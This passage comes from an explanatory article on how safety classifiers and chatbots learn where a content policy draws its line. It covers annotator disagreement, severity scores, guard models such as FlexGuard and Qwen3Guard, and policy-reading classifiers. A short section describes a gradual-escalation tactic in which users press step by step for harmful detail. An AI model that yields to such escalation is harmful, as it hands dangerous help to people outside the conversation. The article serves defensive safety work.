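where $g$ is the classifier's score and $\ell$ is the loss. The first term pushes the score up and the second pushes it down. If $r_i$ is 0.25, the second term has a weight of 3, because for every such case inside the class there are three similar ones outside it. In principle, a developer could use this to learn a safety boundary from harmless requests alone.

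On artificial data, the method was nearly as accurate as classifiers trained on both classes (81.2% against 81.4% in one setup, and 90.2% against 93.6% in the least favourable). It did worse at telling photographs of airplanes from each of nine other kinds of picture, with 70% to 91% accuracy against 81% to 96% for classifiers trained on both classes. The confidences for the photographs came from a classifier that had already seen both classes, so this experiment tested the formula rather than people's judgement.

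The formula also requires examples from the region where the other class occurs. If all the examples are clearly harmless requests, every $r_i$ is close to 1 and the second term almost vanishes. If every $r_i$ were exactly 1, the best classifier would label everything harmless. Small errors in $r_i$ also matter, since an annotator who answers 98% instead of 99% doubles the weight of the second term. Positive-confidence learning therefore needs borderline cases as much as learning from verdict labels does.

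Random errors in the confidences did little damage in the artificial tests until they became large. Systematic errors are harder to correct. *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence* (Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama, 2020) presents a method, but the developer must know beforehand what share of the positive cases a classifier should get wrong. Collecting more answers from the same annotators doesn't supply the missing information, as with the bias of 5 above.

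### Putting cases in order

Annotators can avoid numbers altogether by comparing cases. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, used a technique called best-worst scaling on 6,000 comments from Reddit. Annotators saw four comments at a time and picked the most and the least offensive. One such answer settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. Each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, which gives 48 judgements per comment. The score is

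$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most offensive} - \text{times chosen as least offensive}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A comment that people chose as the most offensive 30 times and the least offensive 6 times would score 0.5. To check reliability, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the answers in half and computed scores from each half. The two sets had an average correlation of 0.88.

People who have just read several very offensive comments may stop noticing moderately offensive ones when they label comments the ordinary way. Comparisons avoid this problem because people can still tell which of two comments is worse. But the comparisons don't involve a policy, so a comment that scores 0.5 could be on either side of a company's line. The score also depends on the other comments in the collection, so adding thousands of worse ones would lower it.

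Adding the line after the comments are ranked takes few verdicts. If the 6,000 comments were in the right order, repeated halving would find the dividing point with about 13 verdicts. A real ranking contains mistakes, particularly among nearly equal comments, so a developer would need more verdicts around the dividing point.

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) shows how much comparisons can reduce the number of questions a learner must ask. The learner can ask for the verdict on one case or ask which of two cases is nearer the boundary. For $n$ cases with two features each and a straight-line boundary, a learner that asks only for verdicts may have to ask about essentially every case. Adding comparisons reduces the number of questions to roughly $\log n$.

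The method first collects verdicts on 30 random cases, then uses comparisons to find which of them is nearest the boundary on each side. Because no other sampled case on that side is nearer, the boundary can't pass through a wedge that starts at the nearest case and opens away from the boundary. Every unlabelled case inside the wedge must have the same verdict as the nearest case, so nobody needs to label it. Each round has at least a 50% chance of settling at least half of the remaining cases.

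With three or more features, the number of questions needed in the worst case is again proportional to $n$. Kane and colleagues proved that the saving is still possible if the classes are far apart relative to the spread of the data, or if a short code can describe each case exactly. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) extends this result to data that are spread out regularly enough, and *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) considers annotators who make mistakes.

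These guarantees cover the labels of the cases in the pool, so if the pool contains only clear-cut requests, the learner can label them all correctly without locating the line in the gap. Kane and colleagues compare distances only between cases on the same side, but a comparison across the gap would be more useful. Suppose an annotator knows that the request at 100 is nearer the line than the request at 20. The line must then be above the midpoint, 60, which shrinks the gap from 60 points to 20. Comparing other clear-cut examples can't narrow it further, because the midpoint between a safe request at 20 or below and an unsafe one is never above 60. The annotator would also need a fairly good idea of where the line is to make comparisons across the gap.

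### Separating the comment from the rater

Some annotators are stricter than others, and a severity score can reflect who happened to rate the case. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, dealt with this by using a model from educational testing. They had 11,143 people rate 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, about such things as insult, dehumanisation and support for violence. If $P(k)$ is the probability that a rater gives a comment the answer $k$ on one of the questions, with higher answers meaning more hateful, the model is

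$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - (\delta + \alpha + \tau_k)$$

Here $\theta$ is the comment's hatefulness, $\delta$ is how hateful a comment must be before people tend to agree with the question, $\alpha$ is how reluctant the rater is to call anything hateful, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach answer $k$. Suppose $\theta$ is 2, $\delta$ is 1 and $\tau_k$ is 0. The odds that a rater picks the higher of two neighbouring answers are then 2.7 to 1 if the rater's $\alpha$ is 0, and even if it is 1. The model attributes this difference to the raters, so the comment's score is the same in both cases.

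The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, which Kennedy and colleagues take to mean that the scale can distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The scores are continuous, but in practice they are not much finer than five tiers. A language model trained on the ratings predicted comments' scores with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a toxicity score from Google's Jigsaw.

The correction removes differences between raters but not a bias they all share. The scale runs from supportive comments to calls for genocide, and it doesn't mark any particular company's line. A developer would have to add that line separately, as with the ranked Reddit comments.

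### Five tiers and three possible lines

FlexBench, the test described earlier in which Ding and colleagues moved the line between safe and unsafe, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers. Each is graded into one of five tiers of severity: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half the cases are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. The strict setting allows only benign cases, the middle setting also allows low-severity ones, and the loose setting allows everything up to and including moderate. One set of graded labels therefore determines which cases are safe under all three policies.

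A language model proposed a category and a tier for each case, with a reason. Five annotators checked the proposals in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. This raised the annotators' speed from about 25 cases an hour to 90. People who see a suggestion first may accept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so the test's severity labels may be skewed towards the language model's proposals.

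Ding and colleagues also trained FlexGuard, a guard model that gives each case a risk category and a score from 0 to 100. The public training data had only verdict labels, so they had a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, write scores using a detailed rubric. For prompts, the rubric starts with a base score of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, depending on the tier, then adds or subtracts a few points for details such as clear intent, vague wording or how much of the text is about the harmful subject. A score of 73 therefore mostly reflects the prompt's tier and isn't a fine measurement.

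The language model's labels matched people's on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. Those rates are fairly high for a choice among five tiers, given how often Nguyen's medical experts disagreed over four grades. GPT-5's labels matched the same people's only about half the time.

The team next adjusted the scores to fit the verdict labels already in the data. If $r'$ is the original score, the adjusted score is

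$$r = \begin{cases} 0.4\,r' & \text{if the verdict is safe} \\ 40 + 0.6\,r' & \text{if the verdict is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

A score of 70 on a request labelled safe falls to 28. The formula also changes scores that didn't conflict with any label. Two requests that both scored 50 end up at 20 and 70 if their verdicts differ, so the adjustment moves similar borderline requests far apart based on the least reliable verdicts. It still seems to have helped, since agreement with people rose to 72.1% for prompts and 65.1% for answers. It also puts the line between the original safe and unsafe verdicts at 40, so a score's difference from 40 is a rough distance label.

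FlexGuard started as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and first learned to imitate the rubric-based reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model answered each case eight times and training favoured the answers with the higher rewards. For a target score $r$ and a predicted score $\hat r$, the reward is

$$R = s_{\text{category}} + 2 - \frac{4\,\lvert \hat r - r\rvert}{\max(r,\,100-r)}$$

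where $s_{\text{category}}$ is 1 for the right risk category and −1 for a wrong one. If the target is 80, a prediction of 80 earns 2 points for the score, a prediction of 60 earns 1 and a prediction of 0 loses 2. A reward based on verdicts would have treated 60 and 80 as equally correct.

The developers can take the thresholds for the three settings from the rubric (20, 40 and 60) or tune them on a small set of labelled cases. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Its last row, calculated from the tier sizes, shows what a filter that blocks everything would score.

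| | Prompts: strict | moderate | loose | Answers: strict | moderate | loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard, tuned levels | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
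| GPT-5, given the rubric | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Blocking everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's score on prompts drops by 19.2% between the strict and loose policies, and FlexGuard's drops by 6.8%. Even a filter that blocks everything drops from 66.7 to 40, so it is safer to compare the models under the same policy. On prompts, FlexGuard led Qwen3Guard by only one point under the strict policy but by eleven under the loose one. On answers, it led by about three points under the loose policy.

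The advantage largely disappeared on older public tests with a single fixed line. FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on prompts, against 84.4 for BingoGuard, and 88.3 on answers, against 87.6 for Qwen3Guard. Severity scores seem most useful to a developer who expects to move the line or who serves customers with different policies.

### Severity is not distance

Suppose a platform forbids posts that reveal a private person's home address. Someone posts a neighbour's address so that people can send birthday cards. The harm is slight, but the post clearly breaks the rule. Someone else posts a gory battle scene from a novel, which the platform allows. On a general severity scale, the birthday post might score 25 and the battle scene 60. Any single threshold low enough to block the birthday post would also block the battle scene.

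The trouble is that the policy's line sits at different severities for different kinds of content. If $s(x)$ is the severity of a case and $c_k$ is the level at which the policy draws its line for content of kind $k$, the distance is

$$d(x) = s(x) - c_k$$

If the line is at 5 for home addresses and at 70 for violence in fiction, the post is 20 points over its line and the battle scene is 10 points under. FlexGuard predicts a category as well as a score, so a developer could set a separate threshold for each category. The developer would need a handful of verdicts on borderline cases to find each threshold. A category as broad as violence may still contain several lines, such as one for fiction and another for threats.

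Severity scores have an advantage over distance labels when a policy changes, because the scores remain valid and developers only have to move the thresholds.

A guard model's probability that a case is unsafe also differs from the case's severity. For the birthday post, the probability should be close to 1 even though the severity is low, and training on verdicts doesn't teach a model to give an extreme case a higher probability than an obvious moderate one. Severity labels don't guarantee success either. BingoGuard was trained on them and did hardly better than Qwen3Guard on prompts under the loose policy. Ding and colleagues point out that such models assess severity only after classifying a case as unsafe.

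### Do scores written by a model add information?

A language model wrote the scores used to train FlexGuard, and it had no more access to the policy behind the verdicts than FlexGuard did. The scores might therefore have helped only because they were smoother than a hard 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues tested this by training one version on random scores that averaged 20 for safe cases and 80 for unsafe ones, which are smoother than the verdicts but add no information beyond them. The table shows the average F1 over the three settings.

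| What the model learned from | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores that fit the verdicts | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Rubric scores | not usable | 75.3 |
| Rubric scores, adjusted to the verdicts | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Adjusted scores and reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 80.3 |

(The published prompt average for unadjusted rubric scores is lower than the result for its worst setting, which is impossible.)

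Random scores didn't help with prompts and made results worse with answers, while rubric scores improved results a great deal. The rubric scores must therefore contain information that the verdicts lack, which comes from the rubric and from what the language model had already learned about harm. The people who labelled FlexBench used the same tiers and rubrics, so the test favours a model that has learned that idea of severity. A company with a different idea of severity would probably gain less from rubric scores.

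Some of the gain may also come from the written reasoning that FlexGuard learned to imitate. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added explanations by stronger models to human verdicts, without severity scores. A guard model trained on both averaged an F1 of 74.8 on four tests, compared with 72.3 for the same model trained on the verdicts alone. The explanations helped most on two collections from other sources, but with them the model did slightly worse on the collection it had trained on (82.3 against 83.7).

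Averaging the ratings of several language models would reduce their individual errors, but not the errors they share. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine recent models the ten questions from the hate speech study. The models' ratings put nearly 6,000 comments in much the same order as people's ratings did, with a correlation of 0.916. But all nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. They also had a much higher threshold for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the severe end of their scale was spaced differently. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less likely to give high ratings.

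A developer can measure such a bias by having people and models rate the same cases. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, and expressed each model's strictness as one number on the human scale. Subtracting that number would correct a constant bias, but it would not fully correct this one, because the models' strictness also depended on which group a comment targeted. For example, all nine models more readily rated comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall strictness would predict.

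## What if people disagree about where the line is?

In the running example, the policy forbids requests at 70 or above on a scale of harmfulness. Real policies rarely set the line that precisely. If one careful annotator would draw it at 62 and another at 78, the line is a band between those scores, and a request at 70 has no single correct label for a classifier to learn. Most safety datasets publish only one label per case, which hides this disagreement, but a few include every annotator's rating.

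### Agreement near the line

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They discarded 19 raters' work as unreliable, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater saw any of a list of problems, such as bias or misinformation. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

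These totals don't show whether people disagree more near the line. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write versions of the same request at eleven levels of harm, from 0 to 1. They selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle levels, and 100 people rated every prompt from 0 to 100. The ratings varied most for prompts written at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided people was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Some of this pattern may come from the scale, since ratings close to 0 or 100 can spread in only one direction and the raters had an example for each end of the scale.

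In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters most often disagreed over whether an answer was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful". Two raters almost never put the same answer at opposite ends of the scale. A strict policy would draw its line between the two lowest grades, where the raters disagreed most often.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected labels for prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Its annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.55, well below the roughly 0.8 that Google's experts reached on confusable advertisements. Even so, training on the new labels instead of the original ones for the same prompts raised average F1 on other tests from 0.800 to 0.811.

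### Who disagrees with whom

In DICES, a trust and safety expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. A developer who replaced the experts with a crowd would therefore get a more lenient classifier, even with the same written guidelines.

The crowd was also divided. In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the person got back. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 61 raters found this unsafe, 35 found it safe and eight were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. These groups are small, but the history of lynching makes the difference easy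 to understand.

Across 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear differences between most racial groups once they held other characteristics constant, so it would be a mistake to conclude that each group has its own line. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

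Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Someone's background is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a typical prompt, but recruiting a varied group of annotators is still worthwhile because differences between groups can be large on a particular subject.

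### Carelessness, vague rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous policy wording, and real differences in values. Any of the three can produce the same 3–2 vote, but each needs a different remedy.

Careless labelling calls for better quality control. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also describe flagging raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, then checking their answers by hand before excluding anyone, because a careful rater with a minority view would also disagree often. Having people rate a few conversations twice would help, since careless raters are more likely than careful dissenters to change their answers.

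If annotators disagree because the policy is vague, the policy needs clearer wording. Suppose it forbids "instructions for making weapons" and someone asks how to carve a wooden sword for a school play. Two annotators who both want the chatbot to answer could give different labels because one takes the rule literally. Collecting labels from fifty more annotators would measure this confusion more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. Adding a sentence to the policy would settle the case.

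Differences in values remain even when everyone understands the rule, and better-qualified annotators don't necessarily remove them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts who judged the safety of AI answers about mental health, and attributed their disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms. When these differences persist, someone with the authority has to choose a line, or the product has to allow more than one.

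Li and colleagues tested how well a model could learn where each person draws the line. After seeing 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 19.6 points out of 100. When it saw the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points. Personal lines might work well for crude jokes, but they make much less sense for weapon instructions, because the people at risk are not the ones choosing where the line goes.

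Developers can use the labels they already have to find out which kind of disagreement they face. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes training a separate, readable model on each annotator's past labels to approximate the rules that person follows. If two annotators' models differ on fictional violence, the developers know what to discuss. They may still not know whether the annotators read the policy differently or disagree with it. The paper acknowledges that these two kinds of disagreement often overlap, since clarifying a rule can mean taking a side.

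### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five people label each request and the developers keep the majority verdict. A 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote to forbid both become "forbidden", and the classifier learns to be equally sure of both. The developers could instead keep the share of votes, $q$, and train the classifier's probability, $p$, with the loss

$$\ell = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when $p = q$, so a 3–2 vote trains the classifier toward a probability of 0.6. Each training step changes the classifier's score in proportion to $q - p$. The next table shows this change for a request that the classifier currently gives a probability of 0.5.

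| Votes to forbid and allow | Push from the majority verdict | Push from the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4–1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3–2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2–3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

When one person changes their mind and a 3–2 vote becomes 2–3, the majority verdict reverses completely, while the vote share moves only from 60% to 40%.

Such reversals would be common. Excluding those who were unsure, 64% of the DICES raters called the reply about the lynching tree unsafe. If we picked five of these raters at random, a majority would call the reply safe about a quarter of the time.

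Dropping disputed cases creates a different problem, because it can remove many of the harmful examples. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 model responses. A fifth rater judged 57 of these harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. By this rater's judgement, nearly half of the harmful responses were among the disputed ones.

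The direct evidence on training with vote shares comes from outside safety. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on vote shares with models trained on majority verdicts, using judgements about sentence meaning, politeness and ambiguous images. The models trained on vote shares were at least as accurate. Their predictions were also 32% closer to the annotators' votes, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and their uncertainty followed people's uncertainty more closely.

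A developer can get much the same benefit without changing the loss by training the model on individual votes as ordinary labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tried this on images that many people had labeled. The average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right was 0.019 with either individual votes or vote shares, compared with 0.082 with majority verdicts. When each image had only a few votes, individual votes worked better than vote shares. This is encouraging for safety teams, which rarely have more than a few labels per case.

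Vote shares contain some information about distance, but only inside the band. Suppose annotators' personal lines are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The share who would forbid a request at $x$ is then

$$q(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x-70}{10}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 16% would forbid a request at 60, 62% a request at 73 and 84% a request at 80. Almost nobody would forbid a request at 20 or at 5, so vote shares, like stated confidence, can't tell clear-cut cases apart. They also record careless errors and confusion about the policy as faithfully as they record differences in values, so developers need to deal with those first.

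### A category for contested cases

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Both the human-labelled and the synthetic data contained few examples of such content, so the Qwen Team used disagreement between models to find more.

The team split its training data in half. It trained two classifiers on the first half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one became strict and the other lenient. Both then labelled the second half. The team kept labels that matched and marked cases where they differed as "controversial". It then repeated the process with the halves swapped, so that no classifier labelled the examples it was trained on. Finally, it used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct errors in the labels.

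Suppose that changing the proportions affects only the odds a classifier assigns, as in the earlier correction for unrepresentative samples. Training with two unsafe examples for every safe one doubles the odds of "unsafe", and the opposite mix halves them. The strict and lenient classifiers would then disagree exactly when an evenly trained classifier gives "unsafe" a probability between one third and two thirds. The Qwen Team tuned its proportions on a validation set, so its band may be wider or narrower, but "controversial" still marks cases near the learned boundary, whether or not people disagree about them. If both classifiers had learned to classify a divisive joke as safe, they would not mark it "controversial".

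Users of Qwen3Guard can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives the largest version's F1 on English prompts.

| Test collection | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
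| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average (calculated) | 86.2 | 86.3 |

On the first three collections, the choice of mode changes F1 by 12 to 15 points. This suggests that the people who built them drew the line in different places. The mode hardly matters on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, whose prompts are mostly blatant. It also seems to matter less for answers than for prompts. In the smallest version, the two modes differed by at most 2.4 points on every collection of English answers.

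The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 on these prompts, using whichever mode did better on each collection. With either mode fixed, the average is slightly below the 87.0 that a rival, PolyGuard, achieved with a single line. A developer could benefit from choosing the mode that suits its policy, but it would need some labelled cases of its own to find out which mode that is.

In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) let the human annotators of NVIDIA's collection give ambiguous cases a middle label, "needs caution", instead of having to call them unsafe. As with Qwen3Guard, a product's developer could decide later whether to block such cases. Twelve annotators took part, with at least three labels for each case and agreement of about 74%. But Ghosh and colleagues then reduced the labels to a majority vote between safe and unsafe and trained their guard model to predict only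 those two, so the model never learned which cases the annotators had found ambiguous.

### How many raters does each case need?

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could ask one person about each of 1,000 cases, or 100 people about each of 10 cases. Korn and Welty of Google argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five raters per case is often too few for a test set, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per case.

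The underlying research, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used simulations based on DICES and other collections with many ratings. In each simulation, one model's answers followed the same distribution as people's and another's departed from it. Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show which model was better. They measured this partly by accuracy against the majority verdict and partly by total variation, which compares all the votes:

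$$TV = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m}\left|P_{\text{model}}(m \mid i) - P_{\text{people}}(m \mid i)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases and $P(m \mid i)$ is the share of answers that label case $i$ as $m$. A model that always answers "unsafe" has full accuracy on both a 5–0 and a 3–2 vote for "unsafe", but its total variation is 0 on the 5–0 vote and 0.8 on the 3–2 vote.

| Ratings simulated from | Accuracy: total ratings, raters per case | Total variation: total ratings, raters per case |
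|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| DICES | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| D3code (offensive content, 21 countries) | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |

Covering many cases with one or two raters each works best for accuracy, but using many raters per case works better for total variation and has a lower total cost.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many cases a safety test should contain. With 80 raters each, 500 ratings cover only six conversations, which couldn't represent every subject in a safety policy. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical goal. For the same 500 DICES ratings, 80 raters per conversation gave the clearest evidence of a difference between the models, but seven gave the most precise estimate of its size. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their recommendations by collecting new ratings. A safety team could sensibly compromise by getting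 one or two labels for most cases and ten or more where the first labels disagree, though the simulations didn't test this plan.

### Answering inside the band

When people disagree about whether to allow a request, a chatbot has more options than a filter, which can only block or allow it. The chatbot can give part of the answer, ask why the user wants it, or pass the request to a person or another model, as Fable 5 did when it sent flagged requests to Opus.

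OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5, teaches partial answers. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance without operational detail when a subject is restricted, and otherwise refuses with an explanation and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is

$$r = h \times s$$

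where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can come from doing the task or from offering a good alternative. Suppose a detailed answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, a general overview has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, and a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$. The overview earns the most, at 0.6. But if the detailed answer were a milder violation, with $s = 0.7$, it would earn 0.7 and beat the overview. The formula therefore trades a little safety for helpfulness near the line, although OpenAI describes the goal as strict adherence to its policy.

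Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score (share judged safe) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
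| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

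The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with safety about the same or slightly better. Some of the gain comes from how OpenAI defines helpfulness. On its four-point scale for automatic grading, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that adds safety education scores 2. This probably explains much of the improvement on malicious prompts, where the average score rose by more than a point. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims only for that kind of improvement. It keeps the decision to refuse and makes the refusal more explanatory and constructive.

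Partial answers don't remove disagreement about the line. The test in OpenAI's policy is now whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", and people can disagree about how much detail does that. But partial answers do make a wrong verdict less harmful. A locksmith who gets an overview instead of full instructions loses less than one who gets a refusal, and a burglar gains less from the overview than from a full answer.

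Asking about the user's purpose would help when the verdict depends on it. In *Paved with True Intents*, adding descriptions of what each user wanted raised average F1 slightly, from 0.811 to 0.822. But annotators wrote those descriptions, and a user with bad intentions can lie. Asking is therefore most useful when an honest answer would change what help the user needs and a false one wouldn't get them anything dangerous. Passing the case to a person works better for a disputed post that can wait an hour than for a live conversation.

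### The case for a firm line

A firm line makes a chatbot's behavior easier to predict. Users can learn what it will refuse, two people who make the same request get the same treatment, and outside testers can check whether the company follows its own rules. People can benefit from the line without agreeing on where it should be, just as drivers benefit from a speed limit even if each would have chosen a different one.

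Firm lines also make a chatbot harder to persuade gradually. Yuan and colleagues describe how people with harmful aims start with a plausible reason, such as coursework or security research, and then press for materials, quantities and working code. Suppose a user moves from 60 to 80 on the harmfulness scale in steps of two points. Each request is barely worse than the last, so a chatbot that judges each one separately may never have a clear point at which to refuse. A rule that forbids giving quantities and working code, whatever the user's reason, provides that point. OpenAI has a firm rule for stated intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

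Firm lines disadvantage people with legitimate requests inside the band, so they are easiest to justify where a mistake could badly hurt someone outside the conversation. A firm line also has to depend on something the system can reliably observe. o3's line was firm, but it depended on how suspicious a request sounded. A rule based on what the answer contains would have given both requests for the pyrotechnic figures the same result.

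## Does a written rule remove the need to infer the line?

Developers who have decided where the line is still have to teach it to the classifier, and labelled examples convey it only indirectly. Since the policy usually exists in writing, developers can also use the text. They can show it to the classifier at every decision, train a chatbot to recall it and reason from it, or have a language model turn it into training examples. Each method has produced good results, but written rules also have borderline cases that someone still has to decide.

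### A classifier that reads the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and classifies the content under that policy. A gaming forum could give it a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could give it one on fake reviews. They wouldn't need to collect examples first, and they could move the line by editing the policy.

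OpenAI still used labels when it developed this approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for matching human experts' judgments. The model learned from these labels how to get from a policy's text to a verdict, which it can then do for policies it has never seen, whereas a model trained on ordinary labels has to learn from them where one policy's line is.

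OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot.

| Model | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Right under every policy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 82.9 | 79.3 | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8 | 81.3 | 52.2% |
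| GPT-5 Thinking | 79.8 | 81.0 | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger version, without the policy training | 80.4 | 76.7 | 32.5% |

For the last column, the model receives several policies together and passes only if its verdict is right under all of them. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it receives. If the model is right with probability $a$ under each of $k$ policies and its errors are independent, it passes with probability $a^k$. A pass rate of 46.3% would then mean about 93% accuracy per policy with ten policies, or 86% with five.

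Reading the policy gave gpt-oss-safeguard no clear advantage in accuracy on the two public sets. Qwen3Guard, which learned mostly from labelled examples, did about as well on both in its loose mode, though much worse in its strict mode. The ToxicChat result may understate what gpt-oss-safeguard can do, because OpenAI gave it a short prompt adapted from OpenAI's own policies rather than the rules used to label ToxicChat.

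OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better, but it gives no figures or explanation. One likely reason is that the labels reflect decisions the written policy leaves out. In the running example, a policy against "seriously harmful" requests might leave a reader unsure whether the line is at 60 or 75. If experts consistently draw it at 70, 20,000 verdicts on requests spread evenly along the scale would locate it to within about a hundredth of a point. Real verdicts are much less consistent, but a reader could still locate the line better from them than from the phrase.

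Reasoning about every case is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth examining, and in some launches it has still devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning.

### A chatbot that recalls the policy

A chatbot can learn the policy during training and recall it when a request comes in. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this method, which OpenAI used for o1 and related reasoning models. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful and puts the relevant part of the policy into its instructions. The model reasons about a request, cites the policy and answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the instructions, keeps the best responses and trains the model to reproduce them. To do this without seeing the policy, the model has to learn what it contains. OpenAI then trains the model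 further with reinforcement learning, using rewards from another model that can see the policy.

OpenAI argues that a model trained on labels alone has to infer the intended behaviour, which leads to poor decision boundaries. It reports that o1 got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones, and gives the figures in the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024).

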